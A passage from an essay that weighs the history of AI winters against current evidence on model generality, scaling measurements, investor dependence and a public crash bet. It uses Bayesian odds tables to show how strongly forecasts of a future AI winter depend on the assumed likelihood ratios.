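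A more fundamental difference is that current models are more general. Lighthill found that AI worked only when designers supplied detailed knowledge of one subject, and expert systems had the same limitation. A single language model can now translate, write programs and solve hard mathematics problems without anyone writing rules for each subject. This generality removes one of the main causes of both winters, although the models are still much worse at work that requires judgement.

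Developers can now also measure how performance improves with scale, by fitting curves to the effect of extra computing before they pay for a larger model. In the 1960s the US government had no reliable way to measure even the quality of a translation, as ALPAC complained. Its chairman, John Pierce, warned that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and that researchers would meet the real problems only with large enough grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. By contrast, the AI founders' 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, which Brooks quotes, said that the major obstacle was their inability to write suitable programs, not a lack of machine capacity.

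### What the booms have in common

Insiders have been confident in every AI boom. Alan Turing expected a machine that could think as well as a person by 2000, and estimated that sixty programmers could write the program in fifty years. In 1972, scientists whom Lighthill considered able and respected told him that human-scale general intelligence was possible in the 1980s. The AI 2027 scenario, in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, is a recent example. Because insiders were just as confident before the AI winters, their confidence now is little evidence either way.

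Demonstrations can still mislead. Much early AI research took place in "blocks worlds", simulated table tops on which a program moved a few simple shapes. Brooks explains that researchers chose them because they could make progress there with their existing tools, and that they did not think general intelligence was close. Automatically scored benchmarks are far more varied and difficult than blocks worlds, but researchers choose them for a similar reason, and the results may not carry over to messier work.

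Dependence on investors may be the most important similarity. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) describes three overlapping bubbles: companies invest too much, the stock market values them too highly, and politicians expect too much growth from AI. It calls the result a trillion-dollar bet that superintelligence is close. Because the money comes from many investors and customers, no single committee could end this boom as ALPAC ended American funding for machine translation, though investors can panic together.

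The probability of a crash depends heavily on how a crash is defined. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, odds that imply a probability of one in six. The bet counts it as a crash if at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's yearly revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in one quarter. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89 billion for the quarter to July. That revenue could fall by 90% and still be above the threshold, so a severe slump might not count as a crash under the bet.

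### Combining the winters with newer evidence

Bayes' rule shows how such differences should change a base rate. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the boom is heading for a winter, divided by the probability of seeing it if the boom is not.

Suppose someone initially puts the chance of an AI winter within five years at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The evidence is that AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars and that measured ability has risen quickly on many kinds of task. Suppose this evidence would appear in 20% of booms that are about to end in a winter and in 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of a winter.

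These percentages are invented, so it is worth checking how much the result depends on them:

| Starting chance of a winter | Weak evidence (ratio 2/3) | Moderate evidence (ratio 1/3) | Strong evidence (ratio 1/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| 32% | 24% | 14% | 4% |

The answers range from 4% to 67%. Nobody can estimate the likelihood ratio from past cases, because no earlier AI boom had comparable measurements. Someone who thinks revenue always looks strong just before a crash will choose a ratio near 1 and hardly change their mind.

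Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. If revenue and benchmark scores were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1/3, together they would reduce a probability of 75% to 25%. But both rise when models improve, so the second adds less than the first. If the second has a ratio of only 2/3 once the first is known, the probability falls to 40% instead.

Whether a winter occurs also doesn't determine whether capability keeps rising at its present rate. Suppose progress falls well below the trend in 70% of cases with a winter and in 30% of cases without one, where the cause might be that companies reach a limit on spending. If the chance of a winter is 40%, the chance of a slowdown is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%. Halving the chance of a winter lowers this only to 38%, so in this example even a large disagreement about winters makes little difference to the forecast of capability.

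The fifth premise therefore holds for forecasts of a year or two. Two AI winters provide too weak a base rate to outweigh trends that researchers have measured for several years and can partly explain. The winters are still a good reason to allow for a sudden loss of funding, which nobody could predict from a chart of time horizons.

Over twenty years, the trend is much weaker evidence, so the history of earlier booms deserves relatively more weight. That history supports wide uncertainty rather than a confident forecast of failure. Machine translation took nearly fifty years to recover from its winter, while Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver about three years after Brin's deadline.
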